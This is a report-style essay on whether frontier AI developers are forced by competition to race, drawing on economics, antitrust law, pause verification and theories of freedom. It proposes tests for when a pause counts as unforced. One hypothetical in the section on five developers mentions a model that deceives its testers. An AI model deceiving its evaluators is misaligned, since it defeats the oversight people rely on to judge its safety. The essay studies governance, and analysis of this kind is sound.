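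Large fixed costs make price competition worse for rivals. Suppose that producing Q units costs k + xQ, where k is a large fixed cost and x is the small cost of one more unit. The average cost is k/Q + x, which is always more than x. If rivals bid the price down to x, each loses all of k, however much it sells. Training an AI model is a fixed cost because the developer pays for it once, no matter how many people use the model.

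A firm that builds capacity much faster than demand grows can start a price war and take its rivals' customers, so they may overbuild too, in self-defence. Crotty (1993) called such defensive spending "coerced investment" in *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory*. AI developers that sign enormous contracts for computing power because their rivals are doing so could fit this description.

Some statistical evidence for the effect comes from other industries. Crotty and Goldstein's *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility, and Competitive Regime Shifts on Investment* analysed American manufacturing from 1954 to 1988, when foreign competition seems to have risen sharply twice. It found that fiercer competition led firms to invest more to defend what they already had. This is good evidence that competition pushes investment up, but weaker evidence of coercion, because investment data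 can't show whether the firms that held back would have failed or only earned less.

The newsletter Unpopular Front applies Crotty's idea to companies that adopt AI. They may suspect that the technology is overhyped, but consider it riskier to sit out while their rivals spend billions. The newsletter discusses *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by two economists in which each firm keeps all the savings from replacing workers but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their owners. The newsletter concludes that chief executives "can't help themselves" because they must automate to survive. But the trap requires only that firms gain by automating, and whether a firm would fail if it declined will vary from firm to firm.

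Crotty's theory gives developers less of an excuse than the phrase "coerced investment" suggests, because he thought firms in these industries could also restrain themselves. He called this "corespective competition", a term he borrowed from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which firms still compete but avoid price wars and don't build far ahead of demand. He believed large firms in many important industries behaved this way for about 25 years after the Second World War. High entry costs helped by keeping the number of firms small, since a small group can more easily reach an agreement and notice when someone breaks it. This restraint also depended on demand continuing to grow.

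Frontier AI has few firms, very high entry costs and fast-growing demand. By Crotty's reasoning, these conditions favour restraint, although he was writing about prices and factories, and developers may fear permanently losing the lead more than a price war. His theory also gives a reason to want restraint, because he warned that the firms with the most money, rather than the most efficient ones, may win a destructive fight. Among AI developers, such a fight would favour Google and Meta over companies that depend on AI alone, regardless of which company was the most careful.

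### Pressure that the developers create themselves

All five developers help create the pressure they complain about, but it can still count as a constraint on each of them because none creates all of it. When everyone at a concert has stood up to see better, each person can truthfully complain that the people in front are blocking the view, even while blocking the view of someone behind. Similarly, Anthropic's pressure comes from OpenAI, Google and the others, and theirs comes partly from Anthropic.

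Another objection is that nobody is forcing the developers. Cohen faced the same objection about workers, and Ehring lists his four replies. Cohen argued that people can be forced without anyone forcing them. If someone must be responsible, it could be the workers who leave and close the exits behind them, or the capitalists who enforce their property rights. And even if the workers are not strictly unfree, they suffer from a regrettable inability. A developer could adapt most of these replies by saying that the rivals that keep training force it to race, but it would then have to accept that its rivals can say the same about it.

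A review of Julius Sensat's *Logic of Estrangement* (2016) discusses a more general version of the problem, in which people all depend on something that none of them has deliberately decided, such as the state of a market. They depend on it because they decide separately, and they would no longer do so if they could decide together. Competitive pressure on AI developers is like this. Alder has to take its rivals' speed as given when it plans, but the five companies as a group don't have to take their speed as given, because they set it themselves.

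A developer can therefore call the pressure a constraint on what it can do alone. But if it gives this constraint as its reason for not pausing, it should be willing to pause when its rivals lift the constraint. A concertgoer who would keep standing after everyone else sat down can't blame the people in front for making them stand. Anthropic and Hassabis have conditionally supported a joint pause, which makes their complaint more credible. A developer could add to its credibility by publishing the exact terms on which it would pause, because its rivals could then test whether it meant them.

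### A group that has not acted

Developers may be able to halt the frontier together even if none of them can do it alone. A joint halt of a few months requires only that each developer stop its own work, which each can do, and they can all do it at once. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each decided tomorrow to train no stronger models until the spring, the frontier would probably stay where it was, even if they had signed no agreement.

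The philosopher Frank Hindriks gives a reason to doubt that this makes the *group* free. According to Schmidt, he argues that only groups that can make decisions, such as companies, can be free or unfree. The ten prisoners are not such a group, and neither are the five developers, who have no common board that could order them all to stop. On this view, all five companies could choose to halt, but nobody can make that choice for all of them.

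How much this matters depends on how well the members can coordinate. Suppose a car has trapped a cyclist and five people could lift it together. If they are in five different buildings and don't know about one another, it would be odd to say they could have freed the cyclist. If they are all standing around the car, each waiting for someone else to start, they have failed to act, even though they are not an organisation and nobody is in charge.

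AI developers are much more like the people around the car. There are few of them, their leaders know one another and answer one another's essays within hours, and by October they had discussed proposals for pacing. They may have more trouble than the bystanders, because antitrust law could limit what they agree to and each would find it hard to check that the others had stopped. If they couldn't overcome those barriers, they might have no reliable way to stop as a group. But each developer mainly lacks assurance that the others will stop too, which gives it a reason not to stop first but doesn't make it impossible for all of them to stop together.

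The five developers together could halt for a few months, but they have not done so. They probably can't halt for several years, because that also depends on China. No single developer is to blame for the group's failure to stop, just as no single bystander is to blame for failing to lift the car. But a bystander who has neither taken hold of the bumper nor called to the others can't excuse himself by saying that the car was too heavy for one person.

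## What stops developers from pausing together?

To pause jointly, a developer would want to know that its rivals had agreed to stop and were keeping their word. US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, and AI training is hard to monitor. Even if the leading companies solved both problems, other developers could keep going. Developers can do a lot about some of these barriers but very little about others.

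### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, because competitors that all produce less can charge more. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind, since the developers would be promising one another not to make better products.

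Even a court willing to weigh benefits and harms might not accept safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mainly harm people who had no part in the market. But developers could find out only by risking years of litigation, and companies that lose such cases pay three times the damage they caused.

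On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The customers argue that the companies asked about a waiver because they knew they were coordinating. When Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, last reported on the case in October, it was still at an early stage and the court had not decided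 whether it could go ahead as a class action.

### A design for a joint pause

How much legal risk a joint pause carries depends on its design. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
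3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose Alder discovers that its newest model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Alder stops training the model, postpones similar training runs and restricts access to any similar models it sells. Its rival Rowan does the same once it hears, even though none of Rowan's models has failed a test. Both companies can continue with unrelated work.

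The pause Alaga and Schuett propose would disrupt developers less than a general halt, because it begins only when someone finds a danger and covers only similar models. However, they leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar two models must be for it to cover both. Since frontier developers build much the same kind of model, the pause could cover most of their work. Developers can limit the disruption by planning ahead, for instance by having other projects ready for idle chips and not promising release dates.

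The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests several developers' models | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
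| Legal duty | A law requires it | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that an agreement exists. Developers can avoid most of the legal risk by choosing a voluntary pause, but then each has less assurance that the others will stop.

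### What government permission could do

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened a joint inquiry into how competitors may work together. The agencies could issue guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would help, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Informal approval from the White House would give even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from federal officials would not have given immunity to oil companies that had propped up prices together.

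Congress could protect developers much better, either by exempting certain agreements or by requiring everyone to pause. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate. But the law exists to secure supplies the country needs, so it may not cover an agreement to stop making something. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

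The companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. In September, Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver. That is easier to defend, but a waiver that covered only conversations about safety would not let companies agree to stop training. Constantin notes that companies that also operate in Europe have nobody there to ask for a waiver.

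Antitrust law adds legal risk to a formal joint pause, and a cautious board might reasonably refuse to agree to one. Developers can reduce that risk through how they design the pause, but only Congress can remove it. The law doesn't prevent developers from pausing at the same time if each makes its own decision.

### How to check that everyone has stopped

It's hard to tell from outside whether a developer has paused training. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos, which are large, stay in place and have only one use. Satellites can also spot a data centre's buildings and power lines, but the chips that train a new model can also answer customers' questions with an old one. A developer could also spread a training run over several sites or rent chips in another country.

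To confirm that Alder had stopped training stronger models, an inspector would need to know which chips it owned or rented and what it was using them for. Sales records and data centre contracts would help identify the chips, and computer logs and surprise inspections would help show how Alder was using them. The inspector might also need to know what Alder's researchers were working on, because they can make important discoveries in experiments that use far fewer chips than a full training run.

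Some kinds of pause are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model. Inspectors with access to its data centres could probably detect a large pretraining run, which uses a great many chips for weeks. They would find it hardest to detect small experiments or the use of existing models to speed up research. A pause in releases is therefore the easiest to check, but it may hardly slow research.

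Verification doesn't have to be perfect for a short pause to work. A rival that cheated throughout a six-week pause would gain about six weeks of work, which might matter in a close race but probably wouldn't decide it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sometimes keep pacing even if they notice cheating late. A pause of several years would need much stronger checks, because a rival could gain a decisive lead by cheating for that long.

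### What embedded evaluators can confirm

In September Amodei described embedding evaluators as the key step in verifying any commitment to pace development. Embedded evaluators have much the same access as employees, so they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. During a pause, they could check whether a planned training run had started and ask researchers what they were doing. Anthropic said in October that it had given six METR staff this kind of access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports.

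Evaluators can't rule out a training run at a site they don't know about. A company could try to hide one, though many employees would have to keep the secret. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme, which would make the secret harder to keep. Evaluators at one company also can't tell whether another is training, so every company that had joined the pause would need evaluators inside it.

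Karpf doubts that AI evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf says those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He argues that if the evaluators earn far less than the company's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same and the money comes from people invested in the company, they may be reluctant to criticise it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it approved.

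This criticism is stronger when evaluators judge whether a model is safe than when they check whether a company has stopped training. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic could describe a worrying test result a little more gently, but would have to lie outright to hide a large training run. Karpf quotes another critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. But if Anthropic expelled the evaluators during a joint pause, its rivals would have good reason to suspect it of cheating and could resume training. Evaluators can therefore make a joint pause more credible even without the power to enforce it.

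METR has an agreement to work inside OpenAI as well, so it could become a shared auditor for at least two developers. It could tell each company whether the other was keeping to the pause, without revealing trade secrets. The companies would have to let it report breaches without redactions, which they could agree to in their contracts. American developers could therefore do more about verification than about any other barrier, at least for a short pause.

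### Developers outside the agreement

Companies that don't join a pause could keep developing AI, even if verification among those that do were perfect. An American holdout could advance the frontier alone, and Chinese developers could catch up during a long pause. This competition limits how long the participants can pause, but it doesn't prevent a pause of a few months.

Amodei wants to gain time by making it harder for China to obtain advanced chips, and Mowshowitz lists three chip bills he supports. If the bills work, American developers could pause for longer without losing their lead. But the bills could also make China less willing to join a pause that would leave its developers in second place and short of chips.

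Pausing together is also harder when developers release models with open weights, which means publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run and modify a copy. Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires developers to restrict access to a dangerous model, which is impossible once other people have copies. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participating companies not to publish the weights of frontier models, although they think publishing the weights of weaker models is often valuable.

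A company outside the agreement could still publish a strong model during the pause. This wouldn't advance the frontier unless the model was the best in the world, but it would let weaker developers catch up faster. In response, the paused companies could only protect their own models from theft. Only governments can bring unwilling developers into a pause, and for Chinese companies that means the Chinese government.

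### What governments had done by December 2026

In June, the day before Anthropic published its essay on a possible joint pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It added that "any one lab, company, or special interest group" should not decide the pace of AI innovation, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This is a reasonable view of who should set industry-wide limits, but it gives OpenAI no reason not to pause its own work, since each company already decides how fast it develops AI.

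On 29 September, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Despite its name, the accord is about AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary.

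*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord also mentions possible future laws. It could make a joint pause easier to verify if all five frontier developers that signed it let evaluators in. But it includes no request to slow down, and because it isn't a law, it doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.

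The United States also set up a hotline with China in September for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline resembles the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers learn of a danger someone else has found. But in their scheme the other developers pause when they are warned, whereas an incident report may not lead anyone to pause.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation:

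- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and undergo audits.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace frontier development.

One proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts this with the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. Amodei apparently thinks a longer wait would be right for everyone, but Anthropic isn't willing to accept it alone.

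A law of this kind would remove much of the antitrust problem and also bind American holdouts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats could push an AI bill through Congress after they take control in January, although the White House might be hostile. Developers can support such a law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

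Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic. One would have the government require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could do much more with the powers it already has.

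Amodei's own words give the critics some support. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leader is likely to stay ahead. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his November proposals, although one day's trading is weak evidence of who would benefit from a law.

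The best reply is that parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agreed with Amodei on both. The waiting period would also hurt Anthropic considerably, because it relies heavily on its own models to build new ones.

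A law can benefit the company that proposed it and still make AI safer. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. If Anthropic supported that version too, the charge of self-interest would be much weaker.

### Lobbying against the way out

A developer that says competition stops it from slowing down should welcome a rule that slows all its competitors equally. It may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but it should then propose an alternative that would bind everyone. If it only lobbies against limits, it helps maintain the competitive pressure.

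California provided an early test in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also objected, but Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

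OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less convincing because it hasn't consistently pushed for strong ones. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured licences for the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Anthropic's record is better but also has gaps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that the company had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He admitted these were not enough but said they had seemed to be all that was possible. So Anthropic warned about the race for years before it proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI development.

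A company that helped defeat a speed limit might still go bankrupt if it paused alone, so on Cohen's account it could still be forced to race. But it would be partly responsible for having no better option, which makes being forced a much weaker excuse.

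## What makes a pause unforced?

Developers can come under pressure to stop as well as to race. A government order, a threat or a chip shortage can make a developer stop training. If that is the only reason for a pause, we learn little about what the developer would give up for safety. If a developer stops for safety shortly before an order or a shortage would have stopped it anyway, it is harder to say whether it paused freely.

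### A locked room and a hidden intervener

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689, Book II, Chapter XXI), the English philosopher John Locke imagined that people carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see, then lock him in. He wakes up, is glad of the company and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man stays voluntarily, even though he isn't free to leave. Locke doesn't say whether the man knows about the lock, but the example is clearest if he doesn't, because then the lock can't be his reason for staying.

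The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that, for Locke, people are free with respect to an action when they can either do it or refrain from it, whichever they decide. The man in the room can stay if he wants to, but he can't leave if he wants to. "Voluntary, then, is not opposed to necessary, but to involuntary," Locke wrote. Whether the man stays voluntarily depends only on what he prefers.

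Some critics reply that the man's wish to stay can't be what keeps him in the room, since he would be there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that both his will and the lock can cause him to stay. Its *Notes to Locke On Freedom* raises the further worry that people who know they are paralysed may be unable to willingly refrain from moving. Similarly, executives who know that their company has no chips left can be glad that it isn't training models, but it is odd to say that they are choosing not to train any.

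The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes a more elaborate trap. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, but would rather keep this hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black will make him do what Black wants, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain. But Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never acts.

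Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argued that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because everything happened just as it would have if Black had not existed. Frankfurt also thought it would be unreasonable to deny Jones any praise he deserves. He therefore rejected the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. He proposed instead that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

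Not everyone accepts this. In *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Uzquiano sets out the reply that Jones keeps a small "flicker" of freedom, because Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given a different sign. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

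A company can have a flicker of freedom too. Suppose a regulator secretly watches Alder and will ban its next training run as soon as preparations begin. Before learning of this, Alder decides not to train, for safety reasons. It could have begun preparing and made the regulator act in public, but it could not have trained the model. People can disagree about whether this affects the credit Alder deserves and still agree that "Could it have continued?" and "Why did it stop?" are different questions.

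### Four tests for a pause

We can turn these ideas into four tests:

1. **Option test:** could the developer have continued on acceptable terms? This combines Locke's power to do otherwise with Cohen's requirement that an alternative be acceptable.
2. **Reason test:** did it stop for some reason besides an order, a threat or a shortage? This adapts Frankfurt's principle about people who act only because they have to.
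3. **Counterfactual test:** would it have stopped without that order, threat or shortage? Lawyers ask a similar question about what caused an injury, and Frankfurt relies on one when he imagines Black away.
4. **Republican test:** was it free from anyone who could have stopped it at will? This comes from Pettit's republican theory of freedom.

None of these philosophers was writing about pauses by AI companies. This report extends their ideas to pauses, and calls a pause unforced if it passes both the option test and the reason test. The counterfactual test can be used to check whether a pause passes the reason test. The republican test concerns a separate question about the developer's position.

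On Pettit's view, a penalty replaces one option with another, so "keep training" becomes "keep training and pay the fine". The option test then depends on whether the developer could accept the new option.

### Power that nobody uses

Isaiah Berlin pictured a free choice as one in which every option is an open door. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, objects that a doorkeeper may have the power to shut any door at will. People who walk through then do so only because the doorkeeper lets them, so Pettit counts their choice as unfree. He calls this power "standby" control.

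Pettit would call Jones unfree because Black has standby control over him. This is consistent with Frankfurt, who was asking whether Jones is responsible for what he did. A developer could likewise deserve full credit for a pause even though someone else could have imposed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that only arbitrary, or uncontrolled, power counts against freedom, so a developer can be subject to some powers to stop it without being less free. The entry gives two accounts of when power is controlled. The first says that power must be constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows about. The second says that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

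Pettit's example of the second kind is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he is following her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. A developer could similarly give outside evaluators the power to block a training run, though not at will, and require itself to give a month's notice before taking that power back.

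*Does collective unfreedom matter?* distinguishes three ways to control someone else's power: preventing its use, stopping its use once it has begun, and imposing consequences afterwards. A developer would have all three kinds of control if it could ask a court to block an order in advance, have an order lifted while it was in force, and claim compensation for an unlawful one.

Shortages need separate treatment. Pettit holds that when natural limits prevent someone from taking an option, the question of whether they are free in that choice does not arise, because it makes sense to ask who controls a choice only if the person is otherwise able to make it. If an earthquake destroyed a chip factory, its customers would lose the capacity to train models, but nobody would be dominating them. A developer whose supplier could cut off its chips at will, however, would be dominated even while deliveries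 continued.

Some critics think the republican test adds nothing, because they see freedom from domination as just security against interference. Republicans can reply with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a slave gradually learns how to stay on his master's good side. The master interferes less and less, but it seems wrong to say that the slave is becoming freer.

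The republican test still needs care when applied to a company, because Pettit's main concern is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear. Companies appear in his theory mostly as possible dominators. If a developer endangers the public, people may have good reason to want a government that can stop it. So even if a pause fails the test, that doesn't show that the developer has a grievance.

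### Five developers

Suppose five developers each stop training stronger models from 1 March to 31 May while continuing to sell their existing ones.

- **Aspen** discovers that its newest model deceives its testers, and stops to find out why. It has plenty of money and chips, and nobody has asked it to stop. A minister in its country could halt any training run without giving a reason, but has never done so.
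- **Birch** stops because its government orders it to. The law states when the government may give such an order and lets Birch appeal. If Birch disobeyed, it would lose its data centres.
- **Cedar** stops for the same reason as Aspen. However, its contract for chips ends on 14 March, and it can't get others until 1 May.
- **Hazel** stops because a regulator with wide discretion has threatened to order a three-month pause. Its executives would rather announce one themselves.
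- **Juniper** has long wanted to stop for safety but was afraid of losing customers. It stops when its rivals agree to stop too. The agreement has no penalties.

Apart from the powers mentioned, nobody can stop any of them at will.

| Developer | Option test | Reason test | Counterfactual test | Republican test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Birch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
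| Cedar | Pass for 45 of 92 days | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hazel | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Juniper | Pass | Pass | Pass, but only with its rivals' agreement | Pass |

Aspen's pause is unforced and Birch's is forced, but the republican test classifies them the other way around. Aspen's reasons for stopping were entirely its own, though a minister could have stopped it on a whim. Birch had to stop, but under a law that limits the government's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme version of Birch's situation, a community whose rules are never arbitrary but regulate life down to the tiniest detail. The community's members are free from domination but have hardly any freedom of choice.

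The republican test also gives Aspen the same result whether it pauses or races, because the minister has the same power either way, so it is a poor test of whether a particular pause was unforced. It is better for judging how secure a developer's freedom is, or whether a government has too much discretion.

Birch might object that it agreed with the order. Many of its staff may have wanted a pause, and its chief executive may have thanked the government. Pettit holds that a hindrance can reduce a person's freedom even when it is justified and the person welcomes it. Agreement alone doesn't change Birch's result, but evidence that Birch would have stopped without the order would change its result on the reason test. Birch would then be like Locke's man, who stays in the room gladly but couldn't leave.

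### Cedar and the days that cost nothing

From 1 to 14 March, Cedar has chips and chooses not to train on them. From 15 March to 30 April it has none, so, like Locke's man, it could not have done otherwise. From 1 May it has chips again and leaves them idle for another month. Its pause is therefore unforced for 45 of its 92 days.

By Frankfurt's reasoning, Cedar deserves as much credit as Aspen for its decision on 1 March, because the coming shortage was not why it stopped. But Aspen gave up 92 days of training and Cedar gave up 45, so Aspen's pause is better evidence of how much a developer would sacrifice. This difference matters for predicting what Cedar will do next time, even if Cedar's motives were excellent.

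Outsiders would also have reason to doubt those motives. A company that is about to run out of chips can improve its reputation by presenting an unavoidable halt as a safety pause. Cedar could answer this suspicion by showing that it turned down an offer of replacement chips in March, or that it planned the pause before it knew about the gap between contracts. It could also point out that it continued the pause in May, after the shortage had ended.

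### Hazel and the threatened order

Hazel's result is mixed for a different reason. The regulator threatened only to order the pause that Hazel then adopted, so Hazel could have kept training until the order came and lost little except some good publicity. Because continuing was an acceptable option, Hazel was not forced to stop in Cohen's sense. But its pause was not unforced either, because it stopped only in response to the threat. If the regulator had threatened to close the company unless it stopped at once, Hazel would have failed the option test as well.

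The case gets harder if Hazel had its own reasons to stop. Suppose its board voted for a safety pause on 10 February, and the regulator made its threat on 20 February. Frankfurt describes three versions of Jones, each of whom decides to do something before someone threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it:

- One Jones always does what he has decided to do, whatever it costs. The threat has no effect on him, so he is fully responsible.
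- Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. He may be responsible for having made the decision, but not for what he then does.
- The third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks that he too is fully responsible.

If Hazel is like the third Jones, its pause passes the reason test and is unforced. A dated board vote would be good evidence for this but not enough, since the Jones who panicked had also decided beforehand. We would need to know whether Hazel was still acting on that decision in March. If the regulator withdrew its threat on 15 March and Hazel resumed training the next day, fear of an order had probably kept it paused. If Hazel instead kept to the plan its board had approved, the threat probably made no difference.

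Frankfurt admits that it is usually very hard to know which version of Jones we are dealing with. It may be even harder with a company, because directors who vote for the same pause can have different motives. Three might vote for it because of safety and four because they fear an order. The company's public statement might then mention only safety, which would accurately describe the motives of three directors but not the other four.

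### Juniper and the agreement

Juniper would not have stopped alone, but its rivals did not cause its pause the way the regulator caused Hazel's. The regulator made it worse for Hazel to continue, while Juniper's rivals made it better for Juniper to stop. Pettit makes a similar distinction between penalties and rewards. A reward that someone can refuse adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Juniper could still race or pause alone, and it could now pause without losing customers to rivals.

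The counterfactual test therefore has to specify what to remove. If we remove every order, threat and shortage but keep the rivals' agreement, Juniper still stops. This is the comparison that tests whether anyone made it stop. Juniper wouldn't stop without the agreement, so its willingness to pause depends on its rivals, but that dependence doesn't make the pause forced.

This could change if the rivals also controlled most of the world's data centres and told Juniper it would lose access unless it joined. They would be taking away its option of continuing on the old terms, and if it joined only for that reason, it would fail the reason test. A joint pause can therefore be forced for some members but not others.

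### Would a developer race without rivals?

The counterfactual test also applies to racing. If Alder would develop AI just as fast without rivals, rivalry doesn't explain its speed. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a court asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action.

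Competition can explain part of a developer's speed. Suppose Alder finishes a new model every four months. If it would take ten months per model without rivals, competition explains the six-month difference but not why Alder builds such models at all. If it would take four months anyway, competition explains neither Alder's speed nor its decision to build them. Even in the ten-month case, competition forced Alder to hurry only if going more slowly was unacceptable.

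Nobody can rerun history without Alder's rivals, but several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Changes in its lead.** If Alder slowed down whenever it believed it was far ahead and sped up when a rival came close, rivalry probably mattered. If it went at full speed with a comfortable lead, something else was probably driving it. What Alder believed matters more than its true lead, because it may have feared models that its rivals were keeping secret.
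- **Plans and revisions.** Internal schedules could show whether Alder moved a training run forward after learning of a rival's plans. Release dates are weaker evidence, since a company may rush a finished model to market because of a rival while chip deliveries determine when it trains the next one.
- **Targets.** If Alder paid bonuses for beating a particular competitor, that would suggest rivalry. Targets for revenue or scientific results would suggest other motives, though a company may also set a revenue target because investors compare it with its rivals.
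- **A rival's pause.** If Rowan verifiably stopped training for six months and Alder carried on at the same speed, rivalry with Rowan was probably not what set its pace. This is the best evidence, but Alder may have other rivals that didn't stop.

A developer's own account of its motives is also evidence, especially if it gave the account before it needed an excuse. Founders who wrote years ago that they wanted to build powerful AI as soon as possible can't easily blame their haste on competitors that appeared later. But their motives may have changed, so old statements should count for less than recent decisions.

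### Several causes at once

Suppose Alder has two motives for going at full speed, rivalry and its founders' ambition, and either would be enough on its own. Alder would then stay at full speed if only one of them were removed. The but-for test therefore implies that neither motive explains its speed, which can't be right.

Lawyers face the same problem when two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American courts hold both people liable in such cases. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe how more sophisticated theories of causation reach a similar result. The test is whether the effect would depend on one cause if the other were absent. Without its founders' ambition, Alder's speed would depend on rivalry, so rivalry is one of the causes.

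Competition contributed to Alder's speed, which helps explain its behaviour but doesn't excuse it. By Frankfurt's principle, Alder is excused only if it raced only because it had to, but it also raced because its founders wanted to. Colburn's account of mixed motives supports the same conclusion, since it treats a choice as voluntary if the person had another sufficient reason for it.

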